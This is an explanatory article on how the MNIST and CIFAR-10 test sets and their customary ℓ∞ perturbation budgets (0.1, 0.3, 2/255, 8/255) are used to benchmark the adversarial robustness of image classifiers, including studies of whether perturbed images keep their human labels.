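# MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets as benchmarks for the ℓ∞ robustness of image classifiers

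## The two test sets and the ℓ∞ perturbation ball

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are public collections of small labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs. Each includes a test set of 10,000 images, which researchers keep out of training and use to measure the accuracy of image classifiers. An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. Most studies of classifiers that resist small, deliberately chosen changes to an image also use these test sets, usually with an ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") bound, which limits how much any single pixel value may change.

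A classifier can be right on nearly every test image and wrong on nearly all of the same images after a slight alteration. Ordinary test scores do not reveal this failure, which motivates research on robustness. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a clear example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They trained a logistic regression model, which multiplies each pixel value by a learned weight and classifies the image by the sum, to distinguish MNIST 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6%. They then changed every pixel value by 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank paper and 1 is full ink, raising or lowering each one according to the sign of its weight. The error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read digits altered by that much. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples.

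If an image has $n$ pixels and the weights have average magnitude $m$, shifting every pixel by ε in its worst direction changes the weighted sum of the pixels by $\epsilon m n$. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a shift of 0.25 per pixel changes the sum by $196m$. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and with weights of equal magnitude they typically change the sum by only about $7m$. The large change therefore comes from coordinating the shifts across pixels, and it grows with the number of pixels even when ε stays fixed.

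Neural networks do not simply add up weighted pixels, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the network's loss (its measure of error) responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $J$ the loss. At ε = 0.25, one of their MNIST networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Much smaller changes can be enough for larger photographs. In an example from the same paper, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, an unnoticeable change switches GoogLeNet's label from "panda" to "gibbon". GoogLeNet is a large network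 that classifies photographs, and ε was 0.007 on its input scale, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store.

### MNIST

MNIST takes its digits from a large collection of handwritten characters that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in the early 1990s. NIST's training digits came from about 2,000 Census Bureau employees and its test digits from 500 high-school students, whose writing was considerably harder to recognise. A poor score on NIST's test set could therefore reflect the change of writers as much as any weakness in the method. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that, to remove this problem, they put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, then added employees' digits until each set held 60,000.

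MNIST's creators published all 60,000 training images but only 10,000 of the 60,000 test images. Yadav and Bottou (*Cold Case*, 2019) suggest that the full test set may have been inconveniently slow to handle on the computers of the time. The other 50,000 digits were lost for about twenty-five years, until Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them from the NIST originals.

To make the MNIST images, LeCun and colleagues shrank NIST's black-and-white scans to fit a 20×20-pixel box, which produced some grey along the edges of the strokes. They then placed each digit in a 28×28 image, with its centre of mass at the centre. Each of the 784 pixels has a whole-number value from 0 (background) to 255 (ink). Most values are close to 0 or 255, and Goodfellow and colleagues call the images "essentially binary".

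Sources disagree about which half of the MNIST test set is easier. LeCun and colleagues' page states that the first 5,000 test images come from NIST's training collection, which census employees wrote, and are "cleaner and easier than the last 5000". Yadav and Bottou found the opposite order. They reconstructed the lost processing steps closely enough to match each MNIST digit to its NIST source and anonymous writer number. The first 5,001 test images are students' digits, from a block of 250 writer numbers. The remaining 4,999 are employees' digits in their original NIST sequence, written by only 48 people. Both sources agree that the employees wrote more cleanly, and Yadav and Bottou add that these clean images contribute little to the total test error. The second half is almost certainly the easier one, because matching individual images to their sources is much better evidence than a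 note in the file format description.

Anyone who evaluates on only the first 1,000 MNIST test images to save computing time is testing on students' handwriting alone, and should expect a somewhat lower score than on the full set. The full set is also less varied than its size suggests, because at most 298 people wrote its 10,000 digits and 48 of them wrote half.

### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 began as a by-product of work on a larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. Researchers at MIT and New York University built that collection by searching the web for every non-abstract English noun in WordNet, a lexical database. They kept roughly the first 3,000 results per word and shrank them to 32×32 pixels. Each image's only label was the search term that had found it, and image search at the time produced very unreliable labels.

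Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, describes how he and his colleagues made a clean subset. They paid students by the hour, so that nobody had a reason to rush. Each student took one class and removed the pictures that did not belong from those found under the class name and narrower terms (such as "cargo ship" and "frigate" for "ship"). A picture had to be photo-realistic and show one prominent instance of the object, and the class name had to be a likely answer to the question "What is in this picture?" Odd viewpoints and partly hidden objects were acceptable if the student could still identify the object. Krizhevsky's team then checked every label themselves and removed duplicates, including re-saved copies of the same file.

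CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, 6,000 for each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 5,000 randomly chosen images of each class, and the test set has the other 1,000. A classifier that gives every test image the same label therefore scores exactly 10%. The classes do not overlap. According to *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky's web page that distributes the files, "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. Each image has 1,024 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. In this field, "pixel value" means one of these numbers, not all three values of a pixel.

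CIFAR-10's parent collection is no longer officially distributed. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *CIFAR-10* (2009) record, the collection was retracted over sensitive material. The repository still lists CIFAR-10 itself, with the standard split of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images.

Neither MNIST nor CIFAR-10 has an official validation set, which is a set of images used to choose between versions of a model before the final test. MNIST is divided into training and test images, and CIFAR-10 into five training batches and one test batch. Researchers who want validation images must hold back part of the training set, and there is no standard for which images to hold back or how many.

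### The ℓ∞ ball

To ask whether a classifier resists small changes, one first has to fix what counts as small. Write an image as a list $x$ of $d$ pixel values, each divided by 255 so that it runs from 0 to 1, with $d = 784$ for MNIST and $d = 3{,}072$ for CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ ball of size ε around $x$ is the set

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{\,x' \in [0,1]^d : \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon\,\}$$

The ℓ∞ perturbation ball around an image contains every valid image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. It is named after the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value in a list of numbers. The budget ε applies to each pixel value separately, so an adversary who changes one value by the full ε can still change all the others by as much.

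A mid-grey pixel is stored as 128, or about 0.502 on the unit scale. With ε = 0.3, it can change to any value from 0.202 to 0.802 (52 to 204 in stored values), which is fairly dark to fairly light. With ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), it can move only between 120 and 136. The allowed range is narrower near the ends of the scale because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.3, a blank MNIST pixel at 0 can only rise, to at most 0.3, and a fully inked one at 1 can fall only to 0.7.

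Four budgets are customary, two for each collection:

| Test set | ε budget | Budget on the 0–255 scale | Whole values open to a pixel stored as 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 25.5 | 103 to 153 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 | 52 to 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 (about 0.008) | 2 | 126 to 130 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (about 0.031) | 8 | 120 to 136 |

Values of ε are comparable only when the pixels are on the same scale. Goodfellow and colleagues also reported an 87.15% error rate on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, but they had preprocessed the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Their ε is therefore not 0.1 on the unit scale, which would be about three times 8/255, and their result is not directly comparable with modern results at 8/255.

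The ℓ∞ ball is meant to approximate the set of images that look the same to a person as the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose it as a natural first way to capture perceptual similarity, and named richer notions of similarity as an important direction for later work. The ball includes some images that look different from the original and leaves out some that look the same. For example, sliding a digit one pixel to the left barely changes how it looks, but can change values at the edge of a stroke from 0 to 1, which is far outside any of the four balls.

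### Four kinds of accuracy

Once ε is fixed, four different percentages can describe the same classifier on the same test set.

- **Clean accuracy** is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly.
- **True robust accuracy** is the share of test images for which the classifier gives the correct label at every point of the ℓ∞ ball, the original image included.
- **Empirical robust accuracy** is the share that the classifier labels correctly and for which a particular set of attacks, programs that search the ball for a misclassified image, found none.
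- **Certified accuracy** is the share for which a verifier, a program that attempts a mathematical proof, has shown that the correct label holds throughout the ball.

The true robust accuracy of most networks is unknown. Checking every image in the ball is infeasible, since a CIFAR-10 ball of radius 8/255 contains at least $9^{3072}$ images even when only integer pixel values from 0 to 255 are counted. The alternative is to search for the image with the highest loss, but for a neural network this is a hard optimisation problem with many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues point out that one can never be certain a given attack has found the worst case.

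The two measurable quantities therefore enclose the unknown one:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{empirical robust accuracy}$$

Certified accuracy is at most robust accuracy, because any image with a correct proof of robustness is robust. Robust accuracy is at most accuracy under attack, because a robust image's ball contains no error for an attack to find. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) makes the equivalent point that if an attack succeeds on a fraction $E_1$ of the inputs, at most a fraction $1 - E_1$ can be robust. Clean accuracy is at least as high as all three, since each requires the right label on the original image.

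Suppose a classifier labels 9,800 of 10,000 test images correctly. Attacks find misclassified points in the perturbation balls around 600 of these, and a verifier proves that another 8,500 are robust. Clean accuracy is then 98%, empirical robust accuracy 92% and certified accuracy 85%. The remaining 700 images have neither a proof nor a counterexample, so true robust accuracy could lie anywhere from 85% to 92%. More attacks can only lower the upper bound, and more sound verifiers can only raise the lower one.

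The ordering can also reveal software bugs. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) compares its certified accuracy with results from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and finds the empirical accuracy higher at every budget, as expected if the code is correct. If an image had both a proof of robustness and a successful attack in the same ball, one of the programs would have a bug, but finding no such image does not show that every proof is correct.

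Papers use the term "empirical robust accuracy" in different ways. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) follows the common usage, applying it to performance against a fixed set of attacks, and calls the certified share verified robust accuracy (VRA). *Cascading Robustness Verification* uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the share of inputs that a verifier proves robust, so a reader who assumes the common meaning would mistake a lower bound on robust accuracy for an upper bound.

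## How the MNIST budgets of 0.1 and 0.3 were chosen

The papers that established 0.1 and 0.3 as the MNIST budgets give no reason for either value. The closest is a footnote by Goodfellow and colleagues about a different value, 0.25.

### Where the numbers came from

In that footnote, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that because MNIST pixels are nearly binary, a classifier should cope, as human readers do, when each value moves up or down by as much as 0.25, a range of width 0.5. They also argued in the same paper that it makes no sense for a classifier to react to changes smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, because an 8-bit image file discards them. This stricter argument would give a budget of about 0.004. The value they used on MNIST is more than sixty times larger, and their only argument for it is the one in the footnote.

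Three years later, Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their MNIST network at 0.3. They explained why they chose an ℓ∞ ball, but not why they chose that size. A public contest probably did as much as the paper to establish 0.3 as the budget. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) published their training code, kept the network's weights secret at first, and invited anyone to send in an altered copy of all 10,000 test images, with no pixel value more than 0.3 from the original. They gave no reason for this limit in the rules. After releasing the weights in October 2017, the organisers kept a leaderboard of attacks on the network and accepted entries until May 2022, which gave anyone who invented a new attack a reason to report a result at 0.3.

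The 0.1 budget comes from early work on certified training, which makes a network easier to prove robust. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) and the concurrent *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) both report MNIST guarantees at 0.1 but give no reason for choosing that value.

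The most likely explanation is that 0.1 was about the largest budget the proofs could handle. Raghunathan and colleagues knew of the larger budget, since they trained a comparison network against attacks at 0.3. Yet they tuned all their networks at 0.1, where their guarantee still allowed up to 35% error. Wong and Kolter did much better on MNIST, guaranteeing at most 5.8% error, but when they moved to photographs of house numbers they cut the budget to 0.01 and could only guarantee an error rate of at most about 41%. Their use of a smaller budget on a harder task suggests that they chose it based on what their method could prove.

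### Invisible, readable or merely customary

A budget can be chosen because people cannot see changes of that size, because they can see them but still give the image the same label, or because earlier papers used it and new results need to be comparable.

*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a trade-off in which a larger ε fools the classifier more often but is easier for a person to detect. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) describes choosing ε small enough to be imperceptible yet large enough to make the network fail, but then cites Goodfellow's 0.25 for MNIST, although a perturbation of that size is easy to see. Raghunathan and colleagues more carefully called the ℓ∞ bound a commonly used proxy for "imperceptible" and acknowledged that a formal definition is difficult.

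Both MNIST budgets allow visible changes, so neither can be justified by invisibility. At 0.3, an attack can turn parts of the blank background plainly grey, and even a change of 0.1 shows against a flat background. Custom is a good reason to keep using the same budgets, because it makes results comparable, but it doesn't help readers interpret those results. The remaining justification is the claim in Goodfellow's footnote that people would still read the same digit.

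### The grey image and the rounding trick

That claim must fail by ε = 0.5. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey image. A classifier can give that grey image only one label. If it labels it "3", it makes an error within the ball of every test image that is not a 3. True robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of the most common digit, roughly one image in ten, which a classifier can reach by giving every image the same label.

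Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, where no classifier can be that robust. The earlier paper tested only with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and evidently did not find the grey image.

Below 0.5, MNIST offers classifiers an easy way out. At ε = 0.3, blank pixels stay at or below 0.3 and fully inked ones at or above 0.7, so a classifier that first rounds every value at 0.5 turns both back into what they were, and the attack on those pixels disappears. More generally, rounding restores any pixel whose original value is more than ε away from 0.5:

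$$|x_i - 0.5| > \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{round}(x'_i) = \mathrm{round}(x_i)$$

If a classifier first rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can flip only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8, which on MNIST are mostly the grey edges of strokes. A budget of 0.1 narrows that range to 0.4 to 0.6, so for this classifier the two budgets differ only in how many edge pixels the attacker can flip.

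Rounding lowers ordinary accuracy only slightly because few MNIST pixels are grey. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) confirmed that grey pixels are rare with a histogram of pixel values in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Wong and Kolter remarked in passing that rounding is "a reasonable defense" on MNIST.

Mądry and colleagues found that their network had learned something close to this trick. They had used adversarial training, in which an attack perturbs the training images at each step and the network learns from the perturbed versions. When they inspected the first layer, they found that it used only three of its 32 filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image), and that each of the three had a single non-zero weight. A filter with one weight merely rescales the picture. Together with the offset and cut-off that follow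 it, each of these filters computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta) = \max(0,\ \alpha x - \beta)$$

where $x$ is a pixel value and α and β are learned constants. With α positive, the result is zero for any pixel below β/α, so an attacker gains nothing by changing a pixel that starts more than ε below that threshold. The rest of the network worked from three copies of the image, each with a different threshold. The output layer also had strongly uneven biases for the ten digits. Mądry's team suggested that some digits are easier to attack and that the network had become more conservative about predicting them.

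They then tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes a step to raise the loss and then returns to the ball, fooled the hand-built networks on every test image. One possible reason is that the formula's output is flat below the threshold but rises steadily above it, so changes to inked pixels still affect the output, whereas true rounding would remove them.

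The adversarially trained network worked at 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger budgets, as one would expect if it had fitted its thresholds to the training budget. A good score at 0.3 thus depends partly on MNIST's black-and-white strokes, and is weak evidence that the same method would work on photographs, where pixels take the full range of values between black and white.

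### Distances between differently labelled images

Another way to judge a budget is to ask how far apart the classes are. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, wanted to know whether a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. For every training image, they searched the training set for the nearest image with a different label, measuring distance by the ℓ∞ norm. They then did the same from every test image to the training set. The smallest distances they found were:

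| Dataset | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image | Largest customary ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 8/255 (about 0.031) |

These distances have to exceed 2ε. If two images with different labels are no more than 2ε apart, their balls overlap, and an image in the overlap would need both labels. The CIFAR-10 distances are well above 2ε, which is about 0.063 for ε = 8/255. For MNIST, Yang and colleagues made the comparison with the smaller budget, 0.1, which leaves a wide margin. At 0.3 the margin is much smaller, because 2ε is 0.6 and the smallest distance is 0.737. Balls around training images with different labels first meet at about ε = 0.37, so at 0.4 no classifier can be robust on all 60,000 training images.

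Yang and colleagues also proved that a perfectly robust classifier is possible if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose that images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and that a classifier picks the class with the nearest member. An image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. Moving it by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier is still right.

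Building this classifier, however, would require every image that could ever belong to each class. A real classifier has only its training set, and a new 4 may well lie nearer to some training 9 than to any training 4. Yang's team acknowledged that their measurements cover only the images in the datasets and do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the wider distribution.

Even a perfect version of this result would not show that people would read every image in the ball as the same digit. The distances are measured only between images in the dataset, and almost all the images in the ball are outside it.

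Distances are especially uninformative on MNIST. Two images are a distance of 1 apart if a single pixel is inked in one and blank in the other, so a 7 and a slightly shifted copy of it can be as far apart as a 7 and a 1. The 0.737 figure mostly reflects how dark the strokes are and how clean the background is.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) also argued, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, that MNIST's creators prepared the images in a way that limits what the dataset can contain. Because the digits are centred and nearly black and white, even an infinitely large collection of the same kind might contain none of the odd, half-faded digits that an attacker can make and a person can still read. A classifier can therefore do very well on MNIST using features that have little to do with reading. For example, the number of pixels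 above 0.5 should be almost useless for recognising an 8, but within MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well and withstands perturbations of 0.4.

### Perturbations that change the digit

Two papers by the same five authors, one led by Jacobsen and the other by Tramèr, asked people whether perturbed digits kept their labels. An ordinary attack makes a small change that alters the classifier's answer but not a person's. The researchers instead looked for changes within the budget that make a person see a different digit.

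Such changes matter because the rounding classifier can miss them. If someone draws an extra stroke in faint grey, a person sees it but rounding erases it. Jacobsen and colleagues gave examples of image pairs, such as a 1 and a 4, that look completely different to a person but become identical after rounding at 0.5.

The main experiment used a program that altered 100 random test images without using a classifier. For each image, the program chose a plausible target digit, such as a 7 or a 4 for an image of a 1. It then searched training images of that digit, including rotated, shifted, sheared and resized versions, for the closest match, and moved every pixel of the original towards that match by up to ε. For the 2020 paper, one author also altered 50 random test images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered.

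People hardly ever disagreed about the unaltered digits: all of them gave the same label to 98 out of 100. Tramèr and colleagues counted an altered image as changed if at least 70% of the people who labelled it agreed on a new digit, and reported these rates:

| ε budget | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The 21% figure may be slightly too high. The 2019 paper, which tested only 0.3, gives the same figure in a table. But according to the text, people agreed on a new digit for 14 of the 100 images, agreed on the original digit for 74, and did not agree on the rest. The 21% figure seems to include every image for which the most common answer was a new digit, even if fewer than 70% of people gave it. With a sample of 100 images, there is also a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

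Robust accuracy counts only the original label as correct, so a classifier that always agreed with people would be marked wrong on every image they relabelled. On these figures, it could score at most 79% to 86% at a budget of 0.3, and a more thorough search for label changes could only lower that limit. Mądry and colleagues' network scores 88% against the strongest attack on the contest's leaderboard, so part of its score very likely comes from images on which it keeps the original label but people would not.

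The problem is clear at 0.4, where one person with an image editor could change the correct label of nearly nine digits in ten. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate at that budget. On the program's 100 images, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered images, its label matched people's 12% of the time, about the rate of guessing. The proof is sound, but it guarantees that the network will keep the original label even on images where that label has become wrong.

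Both papers also claim that training for robustness makes a network worse at detecting real changes of digit. At 0.3 the evidence is weak. In the 2020 paper, an ordinary network gave the same label as people on 33% of the relabelled images and Mądry's network on none, but there were only about twenty such images, and in the 2019 paper the ordinary network scored zero too. A later experiment by Tramèr and colleagues is more convincing. They trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that the larger the budget, the less often the network gave the same label as people on relabelled images. Even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one. Rotating and shifting the training images before perturbing them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

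Jacobsen and colleagues urged researchers to set ε carefully, but warned that one value may not suit every image, because some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. Tramèr and colleagues define $\epsilon^*(x)$ as the size of the smallest change that makes a person see a different digit in image $x$. If the budget is larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$, a robust classifier must mislabel some image in the ball, while a smaller budget leaves out larger changes that are harmless, such as shifting the digit sideways by a pixel. A distance measure that avoids both problems would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to label any image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

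This is a good reason not to treat any ℓ∞ ball as a complete definition of robustness, but a much weaker objection to using 0.1 to test resistance to small changes. Neither paper asked people to label images altered by only 0.1. A change that small can add a stroke at no more than a tenth of full ink and lighten an existing stroke by no more than the same amount, so people would probably still read the original digit in nearly every case.

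## How the CIFAR-10 budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 were chosen

CIFAR-10's files store pixel values in steps of 1/255, so the customary budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 let an attacker change each value by up to two or eight brightness levels, respectively. The larger budget is less than a ninth of MNIST's 0.3. Rounding every value to black or white is an easy defence on MNIST, but it would ruin CIFAR-10's photographs.

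### Where the numbers came from

The budget of 8/255 came into wide use through the same paper as MNIST's 0.3. Mądry and colleagues trained and attacked their CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, and gave no more reason for that number than for 0.3. It made a useful test because PGD reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.2% to 3.5% and an adversarially trained network's from 87.3% to 45.8%, which left defended networks much room to improve. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 declines smoothly beyond the training budget, unlike on MNIST, so 7/255 or 10/255 would probably have worked as well.

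Within a year, 8/255 was a convention. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), Wong, Schmidt and colleagues described it as the amount that empirical work typically considers. It later became the CIFAR-10 budget of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* that they took their budgets from the literature, where researchers had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. But Mądry's team never argued that 8/255 meets that condition.

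The smaller budget comes from certified training. Wong and colleagues did much to establish 2/255, but they were not the first to use it: they compared their result with an earlier one by Dvijotham and colleagues, who could guarantee only that the error rate at 2/255 was at most 80%. Wong's team gave no reason for the number either. Their own results at the two budgets suggest one. These are the figures for their best single network, a residual network (one with connections that skip layers):

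| ε budget | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 53.9% | 68.3% |
| 8/255 | 21.8% | 28.7% |

At 8/255, the network misclassified more than 70% of unaltered photographs. Another of their networks classified 19.4% of them correctly at that budget, compared with 10% for giving every image the same label.

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In a two-layer network, that bound includes ε multiplied by a sum of weight magnitudes, so raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255 quadruples this penalty. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights, and Wong and colleagues found that many weights and whole filters went to exactly zero, which left much of the network unused. Researchers who wanted to certify a usefully accurate classifier therefore had good reason to stay at 2/255, and later work needed the same budget to compare with their published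 results. Papers on certified robustness now commonly report results at both budgets, and the best method at one is not always the best at the other.

Wong and colleagues' headline result at 2/255 looks much better, with at most 36.4% error. It comes from a cascade of networks, each of which labels only the images that the earlier ones could not certify. This bound may not hold, because a slightly altered copy of an image that the first network certified can fail that network's certificate, pass to the second network and get a different label there.

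### Errors of scale

In the same paper, Mądry and colleagues wrote ε = 0.3 on the unit scale for MNIST and ε = 8 in stored pixel values for CIFAR-10. Readers are unlikely to confuse those two scales, but smaller mismatches are easy to miss.

Some papers round 8/255 to 0.031, which is 7.9 levels. If the attacker has to save the result as an ordinary image file, that budget allows only seven levels. Most attacks use fractional values, so rounding usually reduces the budget by only a tenth of a level. The accuracy of Mądry's network fell by 41.5 percentage points over eight levels, or about five points per level on average, so a tenth of a level changes accuracy by roughly half a point. Half a point can matter in a close ranking. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) mentions a smaller improvement in the CIFAR-10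 record, from 70.69% to 71.07%.

Normalisation can cause a much larger error. Many programs subtract an average μ from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation σ before the image enters the network. This stretches the scale, so the budget has to stretch with it:

$$x_{\text{norm}} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}$$

For CIFAR-10, σ is close to 0.25 in each colour channel, so a budget of 8/255 (0.031) on the unit scale becomes about 0.125 after normalising. If a programmer forgets this and applies 0.031 to the normalised values, the attack can move each pixel by only about two levels instead of eight. For example, with μ = 0.5, a pixel stored as 128 normalises to 0.008. The attack can raise it to 0.039, which converts back to 0.510, or 130 in stored values. The paper would then report a result at 2/255 as one at 8/255. If accuracy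 falls by five points per level, that could overstate robust accuracy by around thirty points. A milder version of the same mistake can occur in programs that rescale pixels to run from −1 to 1, because 8/255 on that scale is only four levels.

The simplest protection is to make normalisation the first layer of the network, so that every attack works on pixel values between 0 and 1. Croce and colleagues list custom input normalisations among the small differences that make it slow to bring published models into one framework. A common framework also lets one team run the same attack on the same scale for every model.

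Wong and colleagues also certified networks against an ℓ2 budget, which limits the straight-line distance between two images. To find an ℓ2 ball of roughly the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball, they multiplied the ℓ∞ budget by $\sqrt{d/\pi}$, where $d$ is the number of values in an image. They reported 36/255 as the equivalent of 2/255, which is the result for $d = 1{,}024$, the number of pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. They apparently overlooked that each pixel has three colour values. With all 3,072 values, the formula gives about 63/255.

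### Whether the label survives at 8/255

Croce and colleagues' assumption that the true label stays the same is usually, but not always, right at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues tested it with attacks on their own best network, which classified a then-record 73.71% of test images correctly under AutoAttack and got the other 2,629 wrong. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of those 2,629 images, then the unaltered versions, marking their confidence in each label as high or low. GPT-4 labelled the attacked images as a fourth rater.

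On average the three people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 to 44%. To get a figure for the whole test set, Bartoldson's team assumed that people would be right about all of the 7,371 attacked images that the network had classified correctly:

$$\frac{7{,}371 + 0.637 \times 2{,}629}{10{,}000} \approx 90.5\%$$

The attack accounts for only part of the missing 9.5 points. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny and some are hard to recognise, and the 2,629 failures include about 630 images that the network misclassified before any attack. People were 25% less accurate on the attacked versions than on the unaltered ones. If the 25% is a difference in percentage points, people also misclassified about 11% of the unaltered versions. Errors that people make without the attack would then account for about three of the 9.5 points, and the attack for six or seven.

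Counting individual images gives a similar result. Bartoldson's team counted an attacked image as valid only if at least two of the four raters, or one with high confidence, chose its original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, 7.3% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network, so the attack had in effect made the image show a different object. The rest no longer showed any object clearly.

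A classifier that always agreed with people would be marked wrong on nearly all of those 727 images, so the highest meaningful score at 8/255 is probably between 90% and 93%. It could be lower, because AutoAttack searched for changes that fool the network, and nobody searched the balls around the other 7,371 images for changes that would fool a person. Three raters from a single team are also too few to fix the limit precisely. Even so, invalid images explain only a minor part of the network's failures, since it was also wrong on 1,902 images that passed the team's test of validity.

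Bartoldson and colleagues found a second reason to expect a limit near 90%. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% even with unlimited training data of perfect quality, and the team took the match with the human figure as support for both estimates. The match is suggestive, but each estimate is rough. The team calculated that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, while their best network used somewhat more than $10^{21}$, so they extrapolated the curves far beyond anything they could check.

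Differently labelled CIFAR-10 images are much farther apart than 8/255, but measuring those distances did not reveal that an attack within this budget can change what an image appears to show. The attack can make a convincing bird or horse that does not closely resemble any photograph in the dataset.

Bartoldson's team proposed keeping the budget and removing the invalid images. On the remaining 9,273, their network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. But the list of 727 removed images comes from attacks on one network, and attacks on a different network would produce different pictures, including invalid ones made from other test images. A shared benchmark would need either fresh human labels for each new model or a list that everyone accepts as approximate.

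Each image could also have its own budget. Croce and colleagues' collection already includes a network that Ding and colleagues trained for a robustness radius that varies by input. The leaderboard still tests it at 8/255, with a note that its designers had a different aim. Scoring by individual budgets would require measuring $\epsilon^*(x)$, the smallest change that makes people relabel an image, for each of the 10,000 photographs. People should relabel images much less often at 2/255, since each pixel value can move only a quarter as far as at 8/255, but Bartoldson's team did not test that budget on people.

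### Imperceptible changes and detectable ones

Researchers often describe changes of this size as imperceptible, but a person comparing the two versions of an image side by side might notice them, particularly if they make a horse look like something else. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) objected in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that a simple program can detect the attacked images. They concluded that AutoAttack at 8/255 is "unrealistically strong", because a system with such a detector would stop nearly every attack.

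Their detector converts each colour channel into frequencies, which separate broad areas of brightness from fine texture, and passes the strength of each frequency to a standard classifier. They trained an ordinary, undefended network on CIFAR-10 and ran AutoAttack on it at several budgets. The table below covers the version of the detector that takes only the image as input and uses a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The last column is calculated from the F1 scores that Lorenz and colleagues report, which combine missed attacks and false alarms. The calculation assumes that they tested equal numbers of attacked and unaltered images.

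| ε budget | Images on which the attack succeeded | Attacked images the detector missed | Unaltered images it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 8% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 16% |
| 2/255 | 94% | 10% | 28% |
| 1/255 | 56% | 26% | 38% |

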